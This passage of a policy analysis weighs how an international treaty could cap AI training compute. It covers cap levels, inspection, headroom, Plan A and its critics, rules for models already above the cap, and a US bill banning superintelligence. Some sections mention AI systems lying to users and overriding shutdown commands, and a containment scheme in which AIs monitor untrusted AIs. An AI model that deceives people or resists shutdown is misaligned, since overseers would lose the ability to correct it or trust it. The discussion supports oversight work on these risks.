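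Negotiators of a compute treaty would face a similar choice of date. If the date were 31 July 2025, the cap would be about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming no secret run was larger. Companies that have since trained bigger models would already be over the cap, so the agreement would not be a freeze for them. The day governments announce the talks is a reasonable compromise, provided they give no warning beforehand.

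### Checking declarations and halting training during the talks

Even if a cap is set at the level reached by a past date, someone has to find out what developers had trained by then. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and computing records, much of which the companies already keep. To look for hidden projects, inspectors would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that developers declared, then check satellite images and electricity use.

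Inspectors could use these methods to detect exaggerated claims as well as hidden runs. A developer that claimed to have trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would have needed the equivalent of about 580,000 H100s, and inspectors could check whether it had them. An old run would be harder to reconstruct if its logs were incomplete.

The bigger difficulty is that both governments would have to open their laboratories to inspectors before they knew what cap they were accepting. AI Frontiers argues that states can easily steal the companies' secrets anyway. That may be true, but officials who accept some espionage as unavoidable can still refuse to let a rival's inspectors in.

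An interim halt would stop the level from rising while inspectors worked. AI Futures Project describes a version that would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money from existing models, and auditors would not have to separate permitted research from prohibited training. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such a pause with little preparation, as a stopgap until better rules were ready. The 2023 letter's signatories similarly wanted laboratories to use the six months to develop shared safety rules.

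This plan has weaknesses, some of which AI Futures Project acknowledges. Companies might generate training data and store it for later, and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. If the talks then failed, companies could resume training with better data. An American halt would also not stop training elsewhere, so the US would probably want China to begin on the same day. That agreement would be simpler than a full treaty because the two governments could postpone the argument over the cap's level. A halt would have to start at once, since announcing it months ahead would cause the same rush as a future baseline date.

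### What the chosen number would say about danger

The size of the largest run is some guide to risk, because experience with the resulting model is evidence of whether training at that scale is safe with current methods. But that experience is reassuring only about models that people have used and tested, and few outsiders can have tested a model that a company has not released. Anthropic also reports that its models can already help with known weapons and cyberattacks, so a freeze would come too late to prevent that.

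A power of ten has no inherent link to danger. The number 10^26 looks round because people count in tens and the unit is a single operation. The same limit equals about 3,170 years of work for one H100 at peak speed, and nobody would choose 3,170 years as a cap. The thresholds in existing laws aren't linked to danger either, because legislators adopted them to decide which developers should report and test.

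The GPT-4 line shows that a salient level can be well below the one at which the danger that prompted it begins, at least with the methods used so far. Developers have since used about 24 times as much compute without causing the loss of control that the letter's signatories feared. Nobody could have known this in March 2023. A freeze at that level might still have delayed the hacking abilities that now worry Anthropic.

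Better methods would also weaken a freeze over time. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A freeze on training compute would reduce that to threefold. Test scores roughly track the order of magnitude of compute, and on that scale the freeze would remove 59% of the growth, or only 41% if methods improve tenfold a year. A cap might slow the improvement in methods too, but on these figures a freeze would come closer to halving progress than stopping it. The 1972 missile freeze had a similar gap, because it limited launchers and both sides went on to fit more warheads to each missile.

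To remain equally strict as training methods improve, the cap would have to fall, which is difficult when its main attraction is that the number stands out. Once the parties leave that number, the alternatives differ only by degree, and they would have to argue over each reduction. They could avoid some of this by agreeing on a simple schedule at the start. Dividing the cap by ten every two years would keep it on round numbers and offset a 3.2-fold yearly improvement in methods, which is close to the usual estimate. If methods improved tenfold a year, the cap would be ten times too high after the first two years. On this schedule, a cap that began at 10^27 would reach MIRI's 10^24 in six years.

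## Caps set above today's largest training runs

A headroom cap is set above the largest training run so far, so developers can keep training bigger models until they reach it. Two detailed plans from 2025 set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute of the largest known run that spring. The largest runs have probably reached that level since then.

### Two plans with a ceiling of 10^27

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two hard limits. The first would bar anyone from offering a model whose outputs took more than 10^27 operations to produce, including training. The second would bar anyone from running a model faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre works with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but writes in a personal capacity.

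Aguirre briefly explains that he chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than anyone had used to train an AI system. He adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. His limit on running speed seems to follow from the training limit. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, and he notes that a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^25 FLOP in several months. Both caps are a hundred times higher than these reporting thresholds, and neither is an estimate of where danger begins.

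*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) aims to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence for 20 years. It sets its limits on total training compute and on computing speed in the same ratio. A run at the maximum speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would take 3.2 years to reach the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, and a cluster at the licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would take just as long to reach 10^25 FLOP, where a run also requires a licence. This suggests that Miotti and colleagues chose the limits in pairs, so that nobody could approach either level of training compute quickly.

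Miotti's 2023 proposal set the cap at 10^24, a thousandth of the new one. The new plan's executive summary does not explain the increase, and growth in frontier training compute accounts for only part of it. The old cap was about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. The same fraction of Grok 3's, the largest known in early 2025, would have been about 2 × 10^25. At roughly that level, the new plan requires a licence but does not ban training.

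| | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed limit | 10^20 FLOP/s, for models in use | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Reporting or licensing starts at | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Time to reach the ceiling at the speed limit | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Ways of finding hidden data centres | None listed | Satellites, aircraft and electricity records |

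The last row comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared the enforcement measures in each plan. Aguirre relies more on the chips themselves, which could report their location, refuse to connect to unapproved chips, and stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licence. These features would help less with older chips that someone had already hidden.

### Rules that come with the ceiling

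Aguirre's most useful addition is a strict counting rule. A model's total would include the computation used to prepare its data and, if it learned from a stronger model's answers, all the computation used to train that stronger model. This closes the distillation loophole that other rules leave open. If Claude Mythos did take 10^27 operations to train, any model distilled from it, however small, would break the cap. Discarded failed experiments would not count.

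The speed limit partly addresses the problem Caputo raised, that companies can improve results by using more computation on each answer. But the limit is high. Running a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a system at the limit could produce 1.4 billion tokens a second. If each copy of the model wrote 100 tokens a second, nearly 14 million copies could work together. Even if the model needed a hundred times as much computation per token, more than 100,000 copies could work together, enough to automate a great deal of AI research.

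Aguirre concedes that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and would use liability law and licensing for the systems below them. Developers would be liable for harm from any model that combined great autonomy, generality and skill, even if they had not been negligent. They could avoid this stricter liability by showing that the model was safe, or that its compute was at most a tenth of what the caps allow.

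*A Narrow Path* would also forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. Miotti and colleagues exempt ordinary software by applying the rule only to systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. In the discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, fits that description. The rule would address automated research much more directly than a ceiling of 10^27, but it would be harder to get companies to accept.

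### How long the room lasts

If the largest training run grows at a steady rate, it will reach the cap after:

years of headroom = ln(cap ÷ largest run) ÷ ln(annual growth)

The largest known training run, Grok 4, used 5 × 10^26 operations, so a cap of 10^27 leaves room for one doubling. At fivefold yearly growth, that doubling takes about five months (ln(2) ÷ ln(5) = 0.43 years). Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so developers have probably reached 10^27 already.

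| Cap (FLOP) | Headroom if the largest run is 5 × 10^26 | If it is 10^27 | If it is 4 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5 months | None | None |
| 10^28 | 1.9 years | 1.4 years | 7 months |
| 10^29 | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 10^30 | 4.7 years | 4.3 years | 3.4 years |

The first column is accurate only if no model has used more training compute than Grok 4 in 17 months, which seems unlikely. The last column uses a cautious version of the long-run trend. So in practice, a cap of 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 is at the frontier or somewhat below it, and a cap meant to leave headroom would have to be higher.

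Growth in training compute may slow down. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* warns that moving data between chips could limit runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, though larger training batches might get around this. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, companies could once rent the chips they needed almost immediately, whereas building a chip factory from scratch takes four to five years. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Headroom would then last three to four times as long, but one doubling of headroom would still last less than two years.

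Raising the cap quickly makes it too high to limit training. If governments wanted two years of headroom after two years of talks, starting from 4 × 10^27, they would need a cap of 2.5 × 10^30. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that runs of 2 × 10^29 will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, so that cap would not restrict companies before 2030. A cap of 10^27 would limit them to 1/200 of the compute they could otherwise use in a run.

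### The case for leaving room

The main advantage of a cap above today's largest training runs is political. No company has to withdraw a model or cancel a run on the day its government signs, and a government that doubts the danger gives up only larger models that nobody has yet trained. Aguirre thinks the world would lose surprisingly little once the cap began to limit training, partly because many of the best scientific tools are small. Training DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

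Headroom also gives inspectors time to prepare. In Aguirre's plan, the United States would first ask companies not to exceed the ceiling. Within about a year, it would require them to register large runs and would place new security rules on chip makers. Companies could begin by reporting good-faith estimates every quarter and later attach cryptographic proof of the computation behind each output. The United States would then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries, and an international agency would take over the monitoring.

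This timetable needs more than five months of headroom. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a different agreement, estimates that it would take one to two years to get the technology for monitoring data centres ready. A cap of 10^28 might allow that much time, or training runs might reach it after seven months.

Large training sites are also easier to find, although the advantage is smaller if someone is trying to hide them. A 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP requires 116,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A hidden site with 50,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in under eight months. Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that around a million chips have no traceable owner, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest secret cluster. If all of those chips were gathered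 in one cluster and matched H100s, the cluster could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 12 days.

### Danger below the ceiling

The danger point may lie between today's largest training runs and the cap. If training up to Grok 4's level is safe with current methods, the illustrative bell curve used earlier, centred on 10^29 FLOP, gives a 4% chance that the danger point is below 10^27, 21% that it is below 10^28, and 43% that it is below 10^29. The extra room that would let inspectors prepare might therefore reduce safety by more than their preparations improved it.

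Aguirre recommends a precautionary principle because once someone has built a powerful system, there will be enormous pressure to use it and a temptation to steal or leak it. He calls building systems first and then deciding whether they are unsafe "a dangerous road". A cap above today's largest training runs allows some of this, so his argument also counts against such a cap. Aguirre would reduce the risk by requiring developers to get a safety plan approved before training the most capable systems, so his proposal depends heavily on those approvals being strict.

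Better methods would also raise capability under a fixed cap. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^29 operations with today's methods. A cap of 10^27 would then leave a hundredfold margin, but it would last only 4.2 years if methods improved threefold a year, and two years if they improved tenfold. Aguirre expects the cap to push companies to make smaller systems better and more specialised. That would be good for the industry, but some of the same work would reduce the margin.

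Aguirre accepts that the limit might have to fall as algorithms improve. The international agency he proposes could lower it, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. But companies that had invested in larger runs would resist a cut.

### Raising capability in steps

Negotiators could limit what models can do and let compute grow. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes such an approach, called Plan A, as both a recommendation and a scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, according to the AI Futures Project, it would arrive in 2030.

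Both countries would register their AI chips, move them into data centres that the other could audit, and raise a shared ceiling on capability. Existing companies would still train the models, but all their research would be public. Capability would reach the level of top human experts about five years into the deal, in the mid-2030s. The ceiling would then stay there while large numbers of AI systems at that level worked on how to make a superintelligence safe. Nobody would build one until researchers were very confident of the answer, perhaps five years later.

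The expert-level systems might not be trustworthy, so the plan relies on containing them. As Astral Codex Ten explains, they would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies would monitor them. The scenario is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with one of the authors, GDP grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Countries would trade compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year.

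The authors have several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms-control agreements decay. The START treaties held for decades but have now expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also improve until small groups can train dangerous models. And a country could hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of them and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate.

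That standard of tracking would not be enough to enforce a training cap of 10^27 operations. The world has 20.2 million AI chips today, and 1.5% of them is about 300,000. If each of those chips matched an H100 and they all worked together, they could perform 10^27 operations in 38 days.

A ceiling on capability has a different weakness, which is that inspectors can test a model only once it exists. Building more capable models in small steps reduces the danger, because each new model should differ little from the last, but someone still has to judge correctly at every step.

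### The stock of chips

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, supports the plan's basic logic but argues that the plan could make a failure much worse. Forethought objects that the plan would restrain software from about 2030 while the world went on building chips, so all that hardware would be available for an intelligence explosion if the agreement broke down. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the compute makes such an explosion about five times faster.

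| Year | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time taken, if it would have lasted a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 | 25 times faster | 15 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 | About 600 times faster | 14 hours |

Unused software would also accumulate, because companies would publish new algorithms even when the parties judged them too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could then adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once, and more companies and countries would have enough compute to do this. Each would know that a rival might gain a decisive lead within a week, which would give it a reason to move first.

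How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. If an uncontrolled race would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race could hardly be worse. But someone who puts that risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of compute would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, could conclude that Plan A creates the danger it is meant to prevent.

The AI Futures Project's main answer to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centres would be in places China could reach, such as Mongolia, and Chinese ones in places the US could reach, such as Canada. Chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres.

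Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Detection might take days, by which time the explosion could be over and the cheater could have copied its models elsewhere. Above all, the victim might not retaliate. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own, along with the chip factories and robots on which much of its economy would by then depend. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which discourages a first strike, this arrangement requires the victim to strike first and accept the consequences.

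Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, which would stop hardware growth and let capability rise slowly through software. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. The drawbacks are that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models that reason in readable text may be easier to oversee than small models that don't. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that a version of Plan A based mainly on limiting compute would address the concern and be easier to enforce.

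The objection also applies to headroom caps, because a limit on single training runs does not limit the number of chips, and companies could keep building data centres to serve customers. If an agreement at 10^27 collapsed tomorrow, the owner of Colossus 2 could use the whole site for 100 days to train a model with 13 times that much compute. A lower cap has the same problem unless the treaty also restricts how many chips the world makes.

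### Plan A or a halt

Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, has compared the plan with a halt of at least three to five years, followed by much slower growth in capability. He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects agreements to be fragile. He puts the chance that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide uncertainty. If the agreement failed after three years, Plan A would have produced much more safety research, with the help of stronger AI, than a halt would have in the same time.

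Lifland also guesses that a halt would be more likely to break down than Plan A, because better AI could help countries monitor each other and make decisions. He is unsure, since the same progress might be destabilising. He grants that a halt is simpler and harder to get wrong, because officials following Plan A might misjudge a model and allow the next step too soon. If agreements were very unlikely to fail, he would consider the two options close in value, and the halt might be better.

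But a deal's fragility also strengthens Forethought's objection. If Lifland's rate of decline continued, a deal would have only about a 36–42% chance of still working well after ten years. If it broke down in the later years, governments would have more safety research than a halt would have produced, but they might have only hours to use it.

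## What to do with models already trained above the cap

If the cap is lower than the largest past training run, some existing models will already exceed it. Their number rises steeply as the cap falls, from perhaps a handful at 10^27 FLOP to dozens at 10^24. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP is permanently over a cap of 10^24. Taken literally, the cap would forbid its owner to train it for one more hour to correct a fault, but would not stop the owner from running it for millions of customers. The treaty therefore needs a separate rule for existing models.

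### From free use to deletion

Grandfathering lets models from before the agreement stay in ordinary use. The mildest rule would also let people train these models further without limit. This would make the cap almost worthless, because anyone could download an old model with published weights and add 10^27 operations to it. A stricter version would allow only a little post-training.

Rollback covers all the harsher options. Governments could allow an old model to run only at inspected sites and for approved purposes. They could order its owner to withdraw it from service but let the owner keep the weights, or they could order the owner to delete them.

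Deletion is the hardest of these to verify, because inspectors can watch a company erase one copy of a model but cannot prove that nobody kept another. Running a very large model for many users takes a data centre, which inspectors can visit, but a copy can fit on a portable drive. DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

### MIRI's allowance for old models

MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models but limits their post-training to 10^23 operations, because governments can't recall open weights that people all over the world have copied, though they can stop large modifications. A large modification takes many chips or a long time, which gives inspectors a chance to intervene.

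The allowance is much tighter for larger models. A hypothetical model trained with 10^27 operations might activate a trillion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 operations would cover about 17 billion tokens of further training, or a ten-thousandth of its original training. For DeepSeek-V3, the same allowance covers 450 billion tokens, or 3% of its original training. People could therefore change the largest models very little, but could still change smaller open ones quite a lot.

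They could certainly distil a stronger model into them. In January 2025, DeepSeek taught several smaller open models to reason by training them on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked answers from its R1 model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.7 × 10^21 operations. MIRI's draft would not even require approval for a run that small. Someone might also use the allowance to restore abilities that a developer had removed, such as the hacking skills Moonshot reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

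The claim that governments cannot stop people using open models is strongest for small-scale use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V3, and the draft would let anyone own that many without monitoring. But governments could order large data centres to stop serving an open model and websites to stop hosting it. Such orders would do little against someone who wants help with a pathogen, who needs only one copy. They would do more against a laboratory trying to automate its research with thousands of copies, though MIRI fears that even a few copies could do useful work.

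### When running a model is the danger

MIRI's rule depends on old models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They say the same of a model that can substantially automate AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Their draft focuses on training. They expect controls on inference to be more invasive, and they see this as a reason to stop before anyone trains such a model.

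Anthropic's findings on known weapons and METR's on AI research have made it harder to defend MIRI's judgement in late 2025 that frontier models were not yet dangerous in this sense. Whether AI has "substantially" automated AI research is debatable, because people still direct it. But negotiators in late 2026 would need to examine the old models again before adopting MIRI's rule for them.

The first argument for rollback is that a cap on new training does nothing about the dangerous abilities that existing models already have. These models can also speed up research, and developers can use their answers to train new models. Aguirre's counting rule would forbid such training, but it would be hard to enforce because the answers are ordinary text that any customer can save.

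Monitoring how the model is used would deal with some of this without taking it away. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would begin by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access to the chips at first, and might later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into them. Those checks would not reveal whether a customer was using an old model to design a better training method. To find that out, inspectors would have to read some of what people ask the model, or trust the company to do it for them, and users would have good reason to object.

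Negotiators can also test existing models, which they cannot do with future ones. A treaty could therefore limit new training by compute but use tests to decide which existing models people may keep. Testers may still miss dangerous abilities, so a model that passes should not be permanently exempt.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

An American bill shows how hard it is to write a rule based on abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill is domestic, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also direct the government to seek international agreements banning superintelligence.

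*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that part of the bill would immediately pause work on advanced systems, which the bill's official summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

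Another part of the bill restricts models by their traits, and it matters more for existing models. As quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits. Read literally, the ban on possession would make a company delete such a model even if it had trained it years earlier.

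Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw today's AI. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. Reason concedes that people could debate whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the word "automate" leaves no such room for debate.

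That reading is unjustified, because a model can automate many research tasks without being able to automate the whole process. The charge is stronger for the other traits, since Anthropic's own assessment suggests that its models can help with weapons, and Scher and colleagues report that current models tend to lie to their users. Small models can deceive people too, so the ban could apply well below 10^25 operations.

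The sponsors may have intended something narrower. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, describes an agency that would supervise the destruction of superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as overriding shutdown commands. It sounds as though existing models would be repaired and only superintelligent ones deleted. A flat ban on possession would leave no time for repairs unless the law provided a transition period.

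In the summary, the ban also covers any system that someone could easily modify to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This makes sense for open weights, because their publisher cannot control later changes. But the rule would require developers to predict what strangers might do with their models, and the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. According to Reason, reckless violations would count as well as deliberate ones.

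Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The bill could specify how much help with weapons is too much, as Anthropic does when it separates help with known weapons from help with new ones, and it could give owners a fixed period to repair or withdraw a model that fails. The bill may never become law in any form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That bill would need to define the term, which the current text uses only once and does not define.

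### What withdrawal would cost

The think tank ITIF (2026) called the bill a profound mistake, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. That argument concerns models that nobody has built yet. Withdrawing models already in use would be harder on users, who would lose tools they rely on.

How much users would lose depends on the level of the cap. If governments withdrew every model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, most people could switch to a model nearly as good. If they withdrew every model above 10^24 FLOP, they would remove GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and nearly all the leading assistants released since, and new models trained under the cap would be considerably weaker. Companies regularly retire models, but they usually offer something better, and even then people complain. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older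 GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it restored the model to paying customers within days.

The compute threshold for withdrawing existing models can differ from the cap on new training. A treaty could forbid new runs above 10^24 FLOP but withdraw only those existing models that were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or failed a test. It could also delay withdrawal to give hospitals and software companies time to replace them. A long delay makes sense only for models that are safe to run in the meantime.

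Rollback would also affect open and closed models differently. A company that runs its model only on its own computers can switch it off, but copies of an open model would remain in use. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so American negotiators might see their country's best models shut down while China's kept running around the world. The prospect of rollback could also make the problem worse, because a company that expected to lose its model might publish the weights first, putting them beyond anyone's control.

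A rollback would also give governments less reason to join. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is open to a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. An international rollback would not be unilateral, but any country that stayed outside could keep its models and win the customers that members had turned away. Scher and colleagues describe their more permissive approach as an attempt to balance drawbacks and benefits, and letting people keep existing models is one of the smallest concessions a treaty could offer.

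### How the European Union treated older models

The European Union faced a milder version of this problem. Developers of general-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply with its AI Act straight away, while developers of models already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so its developer got two years to comply, of which about eight months remain.

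Developers can keep selling these models in the meantime. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also accept that some past work cannot be redone. For example, a developer that no longer has certain information about an older model's training data need not retrain the model, but must disclose and justify the gap. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines, and the Act also lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

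A cutoff date known in advance could have led companies to rush models onto the market. There is little sign that it mattered much to OpenAI, which released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify for the longer deadline. But that deadline applied only to duties on documentation, testing and security. A company would have far more reason to rush if missing the cutoff meant losing the model.

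The guidelines also say that a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 10^27 model, that is 3.3 × 10^26 operations, over 3,000 times MIRI's allowance. A treaty could not borrow the EU's figure, because the EU uses it to decide who is responsible for the paperwork, while MIRI wants to keep the model from getting much better. A proportional limit would also leave the most room for improvement in the largest models, which MIRI's fixed limit restricts the most.

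### A 10^27 model under a 10^24 cap

Suppose a firm trained a closed model with 10^27 operations before a cap of 10^24 took effect, and a rival has never trained anything as large. The table shows what each may do, assuming the rival obeys the cap and can still obtain older open models.

| Rule for old models | The firm with the 10^27 model | The rival |
|---|---|---|
| Free use and further training | May sell the model and train it without limit | May train new models up to 10^24, or download an older open model and train that without limit |
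| Use with limited post-training | May sell the model and post-train it with up to 10^23 | May train new models up to 10^24, post-train an open model with up to 10^23, and buy access to the firm's model |
| Use only under monitoring | May run the model at inspected sites for approved purposes | May train new models up to 10^24 and buy supervised access |
| Withdrawal | May store the weights but not run them; may train new models up to 10^24 | May train new models up to 10^24 |
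| Deletion | Must erase the weights; may train new models up to 10^24 | May train new models up to 10^24 |

Under MIRI's rule, the firm's advantage depends partly on how the treaty counts the computation used to generate synthetic data. The firm might want to train a new 20-billion-parameter model on 8.3 trillion tokens, all generated by its old model. The training alone would just reach the cap of 10^24 operations. If the old model activates a trillion parameters, it needs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, or 1.7 × 10^25 for the whole set. Counting those operations towards the new model's total, as the EU's method would, brings it to about 18 times the cap. If the firm spent half of its 10^24 operations on generating data, it could produce only 250 billion tokens. The rival could also buy some of the old model's answers, unless the firm's terms of service forbade it to train on them.

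Monitoring would take away more of the firm's advantage, provided inspectors could stop the firm from using the model for AI research or to generate training data. The rival would have the same supervised access as any other customer, but the firm would still earn the revenue.

Whether withdrawal would put the two on the same footing depends largely on how long the firm has to prepare. With 100,000 H100s running at a tenth of peak speed, the firm could use the old model to generate all 8.3 trillion tokens in about 19 days. A month's notice would therefore be enough to store a complete training set before switching the model off. To prevent this, the treaty would have to restrict stored answers as well as the model, and inspectors would have to find those answers among the firm's ordinary data.

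The firm could also put a stored model back into service within hours if the agreement collapsed. If the firm deleted the model but kept its training data and code, a site the size of Colossus 2, running at 40% of peak speed, could retrain it in less than three weeks. Deletion offers more protection against thieves, who could run stolen weights but probably do not have the chips to train such a model.

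It would also deprive safety researchers of a model they might want to study, and nobody could lawfully train another while the cap lasted. A compromise would be to store one copy under joint seal and let researchers run it only when inspectors from both the United States and China were present. The firm would have to hand over its most valuable secret, and inspectors would still have no proof that it hadn't kept another copy.

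## Whether states and firms that start late could catch up

A rival that has never trained a large model could object that a low cap would keep it behind permanently, and the firm with the 10^27 FLOP model could object that a cap stops it from advancing while others catch up. Either objection could be right, depending on the level of the cap, how the rules treat models trained before it, and who can get chips.

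In the United States, the usual fear is that others will catch up. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies should not waste their advantage or make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Governments further behind have more reason to fear exclusion.

### How long it takes to reach the cap

Suppose a developer's largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, and its runs grow 4.5-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's range for the largest runs. It will reach 10^27 in:

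ln(100) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 3.1 years

Without a cap, a follower three years behind the leader in training compute would stay three years behind if both grew at the same rate. If a cap stopped the leader at 10^27 FLOP, the follower would catch up in about three years. If the cap were 10^28 FLOP instead, the leader would reach it in 1.5 years and the follower in 4.6, still about three years later.

If old models stay in use, a cap of 10^24 FLOP preserves the leader's advantage. The leader keeps a model trained with 100 times as much compute as the follower's best model and 1,000 times as much as a newcomer may use. Neither the follower nor the newcomer could lawfully train a model with that much compute, however much money it had.

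| Cap (FLOP) | Old models | When the follower reaches the cap | Leader's lasting advantage in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Kept | Already above it | 100-fold over the follower, 1,000-fold over a newcomer |
| 10^24 | Withdrawn | Already above it | None |
| 10^26 | Kept | 1.5 years | Tenfold |
| 10^26 | Withdrawn | 1.5 years | None once the follower arrives |
| 10^27 | Kept | 3.1 years | None once the follower arrives |
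| 10^28 | Kept | 4.6 years | None once the follower arrives |

Better methods could let a newcomer use 10^24 operations to match the leader's old model, perhaps within three to six years. But MIRI's draft would allow only approved methods in monitored runs, so the better its limits on research worked, the longer the leader would keep its advantage.

At the frontier, by contrast, Americans have reason to worry that a cap would erode their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at tenfold and estimates that current safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. A binding cap is a much bigger demand than those. If the leader stopped at the cap while a rival's training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the rival would close a tenfold gap in run size in about a year and a half.

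### How far behind the followers are

Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's best models trail the American frontier by several months or more. The gap in training compute looks wider. The largest Chinese training run with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list used about a fourteenth as much compute as Grok 4, a difference equal to 21 months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Chinese developers either get more capability from the same compute or learn a lot from the leaders.

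A follower with good methods of its own could overtake a leader held still by a cap, while one that mostly copies would slow down as it drew level. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone. Both could be right, since a follower can draw level with the leader by copying but can't overtake it that way.

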